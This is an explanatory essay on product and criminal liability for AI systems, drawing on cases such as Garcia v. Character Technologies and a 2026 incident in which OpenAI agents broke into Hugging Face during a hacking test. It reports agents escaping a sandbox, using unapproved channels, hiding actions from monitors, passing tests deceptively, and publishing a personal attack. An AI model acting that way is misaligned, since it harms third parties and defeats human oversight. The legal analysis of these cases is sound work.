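# AI systems as hazardous products: product liability and criminal liability for executives

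## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a hazardous product?

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, including cars, drugs, ladders and soft drinks. Some lawyers, campaigners and legislators want it to cover AI systems too, including chatbots, image generators, and AI agents, which take actions on computers by themselves over many steps. A court would then decide whether an AI system was defective, whether the defect hurt somebody, and who should pay, as it already does for a ladder. Whether the system understands or intends anything would not affect the decision. Some supporters of this approach also want executives of AI companies to face prosecution.

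### Suing, prosecuting and the question of fault

If a drunk driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver for hospital bills and lost wages. This is a civil claim, which the injured party brings to get money. The state can also prosecute the driver for drunk driving, to have the driver punished. The two cases run separately and can end differently, partly because the cyclist only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning intent, knowledge, recklessness or something similar.

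Companies can be defendants in both civil and criminal cases. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues for convicting companies even though they cannot be imprisoned. Damages, in Slabe's view, "only move money between two parties", whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can come with orders to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. The distinction between civil and criminal cases is less clear than the drunk-driving example suggests, since a state can also bring civil claims.

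The main division within civil law is between negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, if a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips, the customer wins by showing that a careful shopkeeper would have put one out. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The customer does not have to find out what went wrong at the bottling plant, and the bottler pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

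Under strict product liability, the customer must still show that the bottle was defective. The maker of an ordinary kitchen knife owes nothing to a cook who cuts a finger, because the knife worked as it should. Sharkey gives three reasons why American courts in the mid-twentieth century stopped requiring injured people to prove carelessness. Manufacturers were better placed to test their products and track mishaps. They could spread a loss across all their customers through insurance or a slightly higher price. And people outside the factory had great difficulty proving what had happened inside it. The last reason applies fairly well to AI, because outsiders can see little of how a developer trains and tests a model.

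Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is a danger present in every copy of a product because of how it was designed. A failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a risk they would not spot themselves. Copies of an AI model are normally identical files, so most claims about AI will concern design or warnings. Liability for these defects is called strict, but most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and a warning by whether it was reasonable, so much still depends on whether the maker took reasonable care.

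### Two meanings of "hazardous"

A gas heater with a faulty valve is hazardous because of a defect that can be repaired, whereas blasting rock with dynamite is hazardous even when the crew is careful, because a rock can still go through somebody's roof. Courts therefore treat blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity, which means that whoever does it is liable for the resulting harm without proof of fault or defect. A similar rule applies to keeping wild animals. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Slabe summarises, would also class the development of the most advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous.

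People who call AI "hazardous" do not always make clear whether they mean that a model is defective or that the activity itself is dangerous. Under the first meaning, the victim has to show that something is wrong with the model. A developer whose model has no defect therefore owes nothing under the first meaning but has to pay under the second.

### Who may have to answer

Most AI products involve more than one company. A developer trains the model and controls its design. A deployer puts it to use, often inside another product. For example, a bank might build a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from the developer, and the bank's customer would be the user. When the assistant causes harm, each of the three can blame the others. The developer may say that the bank set the assistant up badly, the bank may say that the model was faulty, and both may say that the customer misused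 the assistant.

Courts have already dealt with liability for products that involve more than one company. Sharkey notes that the maker of a component can be liable for a defect in it, so a developer can be liable even if another company built the finished product. She also cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the makers of equipment delivered without asbestos could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. On her reading, a developer that has reason to expect a dangerous downstream use of its model may have to warn about it or build in a safeguard. The injured person does not need to be a customer. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, an American case of the early twentieth century, a pedestrian hit by a defective car has been able to sue its manufacturer.

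Officers, the senior people who run a company, are harder to hold liable than the company itself. A company is a separate legal person that owes its own debts, including any court judgment against it. Under the rule called *respondeat superior*, it is also liable for what its employees do within their jobs, so a claim about an engineer's mistake usually goes to the engineer's employer. Shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares, which is limited liability in the exact sense. Officers have similar protection for a slightly different reason. The debt is the company's, and holding a senior post does not by itself make someone liable for it.

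There are exceptions. A court may hold owners liable if they used the company as a sham, and a victim can sue an officer who personally committed the wrong. Even then the officer may not pay, because companies commonly promise indemnification (payment of their officers' legal costs, damages or fines) and buy insurance to cover it. Insurers thus bear part of the cost of both kinds of claim, and their prices and exclusions may influence which risks a company takes.

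The company and its insurer therefore normally pay any civil damages. If the harm exceeds what they can pay, the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Victims bear the remaining loss, and the prospect of liability does not fully deter the company. A prison sentence, however, must be served by the person convicted, not by an employer or insurer.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

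In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a much smaller company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The case is useful for testing liability rules because the parties largely agree on what happened.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities, with some of their usual refusals reduced for the purpose. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype "never intended for public release". OpenAI had control as both developer and deployer, since it had trained the models, chosen the test and decided which safeguards to leave off, and there was no outside user to blame. However, it did not order the attack, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026),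 its fuller account five weeks later, describes such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The main victim, Hugging Face, had no part in the test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads. The rebuilding covered around a third of the company's IT network, according to a BBC report carried by Hiru News. The agents also used four accounts at other online services. Later reviews found more cases, and by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models, according to *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026).

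Product liability, as Sharkey describes it, typically begins after a product reaches the market and injures someone or damages property. The prototype was never on sale, and nobody was physically injured. Hugging Face lost private data, credentials and a great deal of staff time. The incident is therefore an awkward fit for product liability, and negligence or the rule about abnormally dangerous activities fits it better.

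OpenAI conceded several points relevant to negligence, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". As early as late May, one of its teams had seen an agent access the internet without permission and communicate through an unapproved channel. OpenAI accepted that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It had run the test without the protections it applies to its public products or the monitoring it used on much of its other internal work. When it later re-ran the evaluation with ChatGPT's normal set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It estimated that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

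A lawyer for Hugging Face would emphasize those last two findings, since they suggest that effective precautions were already available. That argument is slightly weaker than it seems, because the estimate is for the monitoring OpenAI was running in August, after it had studied the incident, and OpenAI may not have been able to use the same monitoring in early July. OpenAI also made its concession about the early signals "with the benefit of hindsight", whereas a court judges care by what was reasonable at the time. In its defense, OpenAI could point out that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and that it had removed safeguards to learn how capable the models were. However, TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that some security researchers blamed human error in setting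 up the test.

What OpenAI's staff knew bears on any question of a guilty mind. The company did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had earlier caused an outage inside OpenAI, which led to a security response on 5 July, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the agents' unapproved communication. On this account, there were warnings inside the company, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not connected them.

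Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence. He told CNN that the attack was a crime, but said of legal action "We don't want to", adding that a start-up of about 200 people lacked the legal resources and the will for it (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Slabe thinks this was rational for a small company that depends on the rest of the industry, and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it recovered its losses privately. Two days later, Delangue compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people leave to run alone and which sometimes leaks (CBS News, 2026, *Transcript*). He blamed the leak on engineers' mistakes and wanted the companies that build such agents to be accountable for them.

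In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued in November, and its claims included public nuisance, an old civil wrong that involves interfering with the rights of the general public (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state alleges that the attack was entirely predictable, given how OpenAI ran its tests. Although a government brought it, this is also a civil suit, not a prosecution.

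### Two claims that can come apart

Campaigners often demand both that AI companies pay for harm as manufacturers do and that their executives be held personally responsible for it. These demands rest on different reasons, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

A manufacturer can be made to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. A bottler, for example, pays for the harm a cracked bottle causes because it is best able to prevent such accidents and to spread their cost. These reasons don't justify sending anyone to prison. Someone can therefore want OpenAI to pay Hugging Face's costs in full and still think it unjust to prosecute an executive who knew nothing of the attack, or fear that the threat of prison would lead executives to avoid learning about problems.

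The opposite combination is just as coherent. A person might think that product rules suit software badly, or that damages are too small to matter to a large developer and its insurers, and still hold that an executive who knowingly switches off a safeguard and endangers strangers should be prosecuted. That view rests on what the executive knew and did, and doesn't depend on product liability law.

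Slabe takes a position in between. He proposes a new crime that a company would commit when its AI system causes serious harm and the company cannot prove that it took reasonable precautions. The defendant would be the company and not its officers. He is also sympathetic to strict liability in civil law where the aim is to compensate victims.

The two demands would require different inquiries into the events of July. To decide whether OpenAI should pay, a court would need to know what the break-in cost Hugging Face and, depending on the liability rule, whether OpenAI had been careless or its model was defective. The court could decide this without naming any employee. To charge an executive, a prosecutor would have to identify a particular person and establish what that person knew, or had the power to prevent, between the first warnings in late May and the alarm on 19 July.

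## Why argue about products instead of AI minds?

A court could conduct both inquiries without deciding whether OpenAI's agents intended to break into Hugging Face, which is much of the appeal of treating AI systems as products. Experts disagree about whether an AI system can have intentions or experiences, and a trial is a poor place to settle the question. Judges have far more practice at determining who built a product, who sold it and what precautions they took.

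Supporters of the product approach also fear that companies will blame their software, as Air Canada once tried to do. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

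### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has turned the product approach into a model bill, a draft that state legislatures can adopt or amend. Tsalidis (2026) published it for the institute on 24 July under the heading *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*. The bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would make a frontier AI model a "product" under a state's product liability law, even though the model is intangible, can learn, and usually reaches customers as an online service.

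The same section of the bill denies models legal personhood for any purpose under state law. It also bars defendants from arguing that the model acted autonomously, behaved unexpectedly, or had "characteristics of intelligence, understanding, or intent". A companion bill on catastrophes, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), bars the same defences and adds that a model cannot own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit.

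The bill defines a "frontier" model by what it can do. The model must handle at least two kinds of cognitive work, such as language and planning. It must also be capable of causing death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to critical infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, appears only in the definition of a frontier developer. A company meets that definition if it has carried out a training run above that size or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, so a company that has never trained anything so large can still qualify. The number is in square brackets so each state can choose its own.

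The Future of Life Institute's own summary describes the bill as narrower than it is. According to the summary, the bill covers only models trained with 10²⁶ operations, and liability falls only on frontier developers. But the bill, and a later line of the same summary, extend liability to distributors and deployers. A legislator who read only the summary could easily underestimate the bill's reach.

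In the earlier example of a bank that rents a model for its customer-service assistant, a defect in the model and the bank's poor set-up might together harm a customer. The bill would make the developer and the bank jointly and severally liable, so the customer could collect the whole sum from either company, and the two would then divide the cost according to what each had contributed. According to the bill's findings, developers routinely use contracts to push such costs onto their business customers. The bill would void any contract that makes another company cover the developer's liability, along with terms of service that waive or limit an injured person's claims. A developer could avoid liability by proving that somebody else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, meaning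 further training for a particular task, would not count as such an alteration.

The injured person would still have to show that the model was defective, so a developer would not have to pay for every harm. The bill keeps the three existing kinds of defect and adds factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time. An off switch that operators could not realistically use would not be enough to clear the developer. Others are the developer's security, its safeguards against misuse, its monitoring after release, and the rigour and independence of its testing. Developers would have to keep records of all this for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could infer that they would have counted against the developer.

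Most of these factors concern what the company did, so reasonable care would still matter, as it does in most design cases today. The bill does shift the inquiry from the model's mind towards the developer's working practices.

### Rules that states have already enacted

California has enacted a simpler rule, AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models. The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

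The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the law closes off a possible excuse rather than reversing a trend. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In response, the enacted text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its chatbot did, which a jury may find hard to distinguish from the barred argument that the chatbot is to blame. The institute's bill goes further and rules out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly.

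Other states have legislated on whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho banned personhood for AI, animals and inanimate objects in 2022, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024 (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). A 2026 Tennessee law excludes AI, software and machines of any type from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, 2025, *HB 849*). Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed a ban on AI personhood from their bill before passing it and kept only a general definition of "person", although some lists of such bans include the state. In September a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

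Legal personhood has less to do with minds than the word suggests. It is roughly the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, and corporations, ships and city governments all have it. Utah's statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, defines it in terms of rights and obligations and doesn't mention consciousness. Bills in two other states go further. Ohio's would declare that no AI system can "possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits", and Missouri's would class all AI systems as non-sentient. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost objects that these bills claim certainty about an unsettled scientific question and set no date for revisiting it.

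The sponsor of a bill in Oklahoma had the more practical aim of stopping companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of bills in twelve states, argues that banning personhood does little to prevent this because the law can already hold several parties responsible. That seems right, since an employee is a legal person and the employer still pays for the employee's mistakes. Victims would be in danger if a court let a company substitute its AI as the defendant, because the AI might own nothing and be unable to pay damages. California's rule stops companies from doing this without any ruling on personhood.

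### Treating the AI as a wrongdoer

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers convicting an AI system itself when it does something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as buying illegal drugs, but no identifiable person behind it has committed a crime. The usual objection is that an AI system has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch respond that criminal law already convicts corporations, by imputing to them what their employees did and thought, and that some offences already require no guilty mind. On this basis they think a coherent theory of AI punishment is possible, and that punishment could deter harm and express condemnation.

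They still reject the idea. It would require radical legal changes and might have significant drawbacks, and they prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability. The deterrent effect would also be indirect. A model has no wages or liberty to lose, so the threat would have to deter its owner, who would lose a valuable asset if a court ordered the model destroyed. A large fine on the owner could have the same effect with less trouble. It is less clear whether a fine would satisfy people who want to see the AI itself condemned. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) presents many open questions about the public desire to punish AI.

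The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes that when a company has substantial control over an AI system and benefits from it, the law should treat the system much like an employee and attribute its conduct to the company under the same rules. The best argument for this is that companies are giving employees' work to software. A lender is liable if a loan officer turns applicants away because of their race, and it should still be liable when software does the same. Unlike product liability, this approach does not require a defect. But many rules about employees depend on what the employee knew or intended, and attributing a system's conduct to the company does not by itself supply a mental state.

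Under one proposal made soon after the Hugging Face break-in, where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it and then hold the company liable as if the intent were its own. OpenAI would count as having hacked Hugging Face deliberately. The proposal has some merit, because a human employee who did what the agents did could go to prison, and a company should not avoid the laws on deliberate wrongdoing just by using software. However, a jury would again have to consider whether an AI has a mind, and the company would have a strong reason to argue that its model does not. The proposal also treats a company that made a mistake like one that planned an attack. If a dog bites a neighbour, the owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be odd to treat the owner as having bitten the neighbour. Treating the hack as deliberate could be expensive for OpenAI, since courts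 can award punitive damages for deliberate wrongdoing on top of compensation for the actual loss.

### Tools, delegation and drift

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that product rules suit AI systems that people use as tools, but need to be supplemented once people delegate longer tasks to an agent. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

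Calling the agent defective does not settle who should bear this cost, so Yao borrows a test from the law on hiring people. An employer who controls how a worker does a job is normally liable for the worker's wrongs, while a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result generally is not. Heyneman resembles the contractor's client, because he chose the goal and left the methods to the agent. Yao would therefore place liability on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large financial commitments without asking first. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent authority to spend money, he would share the blame.

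Sometimes the person acts on the AI's suggestions instead. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao compares this to a professional relying on a consultant. The lawyers bear most of the fault if the product clearly labelled the citations as unverified, but the developer may be liable if the product presented them as real.

An agent may also drift from what the user asked for, like a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, for which the employer is not liable. Under Yao's framework, the user is not liable either, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect because it built a system that could abandon the user's purpose without checking. Product rules therefore govern both the simplest tools and the agents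 that stray furthest from their instructions. Yao's other rules cover the cases in between, so the framework is less of an alternative to product liability than it first appears.

Yao's proposal does not depend on AI minds. Yao thinks neither the user's unstated intentions nor the model's internal workings are useful evidence, and wants courts to read the log of instructions, actions and approvals to find where the agent departed from its task. The developer or deployer usually controls that log, so Yao would let courts count missing or selective records against them.

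A weakness of the comparison with contractors is that a victim can sue a human contractor, but an AI agent has no money and is not a legal person. The developer therefore has to bear the cost for another reason, which is largely the one product liability already gives: the developer designed the system and could have made it safer. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. The framework would add little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once.

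### Can a product have a mind?

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill includes a finding that AI models cannot bear legal responsibility and that every catastrophic harm they cause results from the decisions of the people who made them. The case for making companies pay for these harms does not depend on whether models have minds. Dogs have desires and fears, but they are property and their owners often have to pay for bites. Employees have minds, and employers pay for their mistakes. In both cases the law places liability on whoever has control and can take precautions.

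In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik, Markelius and colleagues describe some AI systems as agents, in a narrow sense, but insist that this does not reduce the responsibility of developers and companies. They compare them to an employer who is liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm.

The wording of the product liability bill fits this view. It stops a defendant from using a model's intent as an excuse, but does not deny that a model might have intent. Somebody who believes that AI systems are conscious could support this clause, but could not consistently support the Ohio bill. Such a person would find it harder to accept the sentence denying personhood "for any purpose", because it would also rule out legal rights unrelated to compensation. The liability rules would work just as well without that sentence.

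### What the word "defect" leaves out

Even if a model's apparent intentions do not decide who pays, they can be important evidence about the danger. Under an old common-law rule, a dog owner's liability often depends on whether the owner knew that the dog tended to bite. A developer whose staff have watched an agent hide its actions from a monitoring system has similar knowledge. "Software defect" describes this behaviour poorly because, unlike a faulty valve, an agent that plans may find a way around a barrier, and one that recognises a test may pass it and act differently later. The developer then needs independent monitoring, limits on what the agent can reach, and staff who can intervene quickly, because more of the usual testing will not be enough.

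The Future of Life Institute's list of factors for courts to consider includes whether the developer tested its control mechanisms under realistic conditions and whether operators could have intervened in time. It does not mention models that deceive their testers. A court could still consider deception, since the list is not exhaustive, but the victim's lawyer would have to talk about the model's plans and concealment to explain why the ordinary tests had failed.

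As with the Hugging Face break-in, treating AI as a product also works badly when an agent lies, defames or manipulates, because the victim may lose money or reputation without physical injury or property damage. In one of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had not read the post beforehand. A product claim might well fail here even if the agent's design was plainly bad. The institute's bill does not define "harm" and relies on each state's existing product law, so it could leave this problem unsolved. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would instead expand negligence law to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves very much like a serious human wrongdoer, a comparison a court could make from the model's behaviour alone.

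Deliberate wrongs such as fraud are also difficult to address, because fraud usually requires somebody to know that a statement is false. If an agent invents a story to get money from a customer and nobody at the company knew, a product claim might recover the money, but no person has committed fraud. To treat the lie as a crime, the law would have to attribute the agent's apparent knowledge to the company or create an offence that does not depend on knowledge, like the one Slabe proposes.

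## Do courts treat AI systems as products?

American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product, which matters because strict liability for defects covers only products. Someone harmed by a service, such as bad advice from an accountant, normally has to prove negligence instead.

### Goods, services and ideas

Judges developed product liability for physical goods. Florida's courts, for example, follow an influential summary of the law that never defines "product" and illustrates it with a car, a water heater and a chair. A later version defines products as tangible property, but also counts other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in a similar enough way. People usually access AI models over the internet, often by subscription, and many models produce mostly words. A developer can therefore argue that it supplies a service, or that any harm came from ideas,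 which courts have seldom treated as products.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the leading ruling on chatbots, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed earlier product liability cases. In one, a mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and her product claim failed because the harm came from the game's ideas. In another, a court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons. These courts separated an object from what it communicates. On that approach, a reader has a product claim for a hand cut on a book's badly made binding, but not for harm from following the book's bad advice.

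Apps are harder to divide in this way. After a Lyft driver hit somebody in Florida, the victim argued that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A state trial court held in 2022 that the app was a product, because the complaint was about how it worked, not any idea it expressed. A California judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, a federal judge in the same state let product liability claims proceed over particular features of social media platforms.

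### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with characters played by a language model. The companies asked Conway to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would support a claim. The account that follows is therefore Garcia's, and no court has tested it.

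Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024, but he found it five days later and wrote to one of the characters. The character asked him to "come home" to her, and he died shortly afterwards.

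Character.AI's developer argued that the app was a service and that ideas and words could not be products. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, which were the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in" it, and not from the ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

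That last step is too broad. It would also apply to a violent video game sold without an age check, which reaches a child only because the check is missing, yet courts had refused to treat the ideas in such games as products. The division is also hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check is separate from anything a character writes, but a character's "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of the text. Another judge could therefore accept the claim about age checks and reject the one about human mannerisms.

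Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that the model behind the app began at Google, where Character.AI's founders used to work, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway said Google would not have been liable if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Under this ruling, a company that publishes its research is therefore safer than one that helps build a customer's product.

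Negligence and failure-to-warn claims also survived, as did a claim under Florida's consumer protection law. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress. Even if she had ruled that the app was a service, the case would have continued on the other grounds.

The defendants asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that Conway refused in July because the case would go forward even if the appeal succeeded and the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations. In January 2026 the parties settled, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered Google,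 Character.AI and its two founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms are largely undisclosed.

No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope". Such wins can still help plaintiffs a good deal. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) points out that a company may eventually win on the law after it has handed over internal test results and risk assessments, or settled for fear of an unpredictable verdict.

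### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character.AI's other main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awarded by courts. The company argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. This argument did not require the chatbot to have rights of its own, and Conway noted that it has none. Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

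Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, but in her view they had not explained what made the app similar. A video game communicates ideas that somebody chose to put into it. Conway drew on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether a human has made an expressive choice about what to remove if a platform hands its moderation to an AI tool. Conway left the speech question open for later in the case, but the settlement ended the case before she decided it.

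FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because if the right belongs to readers, it is not obvious why it should depend on whether a human chose each sentence. A student who asks a chatbot about a banned book has an interest in reading the answer. But a finding that the output is speech would not defeat every claim, since people can sue over fraud and defamation, which also consist of words. A missing age check is not speech in any ordinary sense, which gives plaintiffs another reason to focus on design.

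### Section 230

The other federal defence comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. If somebody defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The protection covers information provided by "another information content provider". A company that is even partly responsible for creating the information counts as a provider itself.

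Conway's ruling did not address Section 230, but lawyers in newer cases expect it to come up. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University in which Tiru Chabba died. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the attack. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes how Joshi tries to answer the Section 230 defence before OpenAI has raised it. Her arguments include that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with users rather than just storing what other people have written, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating the information it uses in training.

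The first argument is much stronger. OpenAI could dispute the second because other people wrote much of the text used to train language models. But no user or website wrote the answer that ChatGPT gave the suspect, whereas a defamatory Facebook post has a human author whom the victim can sue. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also calls it highly unlikely that Section 230 will protect AI companies. The defence may be stronger when a chatbot only quotes a web page or repeats what a user typed.

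Appeals courts may take years to decide the question. An ordinary appeal has to wait for a final judgment, and a company may settle before then, as Character.AI did. Meta argued that it could appeal immediately whenever a judge denied it Section 230 immunity. The Ninth Circuit's *CA v. Meta* (2026) sets out the test for an immediate appeal, which it calls "stringent". The order must conclusively decide an important question separate from the merits, and any error in it must be one that a later appeal could not correct.

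### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans when it should have ended the conversations and directed him to help. Their claims include negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and argues that he broke its terms of use.

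More families and users sued, and in February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge can handle their shared questions. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and had a "sycophantic design", meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The proceeding is called *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is legally a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. The National Law Review article, from May, lists product status among the unsettled questions and concludes that the case would depend on it.

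If the judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims will fail, but the plaintiffs can still try to prove that OpenAI designed it carelessly. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, another San Francisco suit from 2026, alleges bad design and missing warnings under both strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims under California's business law and for negligently undertaking to protect users.

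The plaintiff, Michael Lines, is a 34-year-old man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT had spent weeks confirming his delusion that he was Jesus Christ. His lawyers blame OpenAI's design choices. They say the company tuned the model to mirror users' moods, had it end its answers with questions that kept people talking, and compressed months of safety testing into a week. These claims are about engineering and management, which fits Conway's approach. However, most of the evidence in the opening pages is what ChatGPT wrote to Lines, and it is hard to see how his lawyers could show that the design was dangerous without it. OpenAI will probably respond that the case is really about words.

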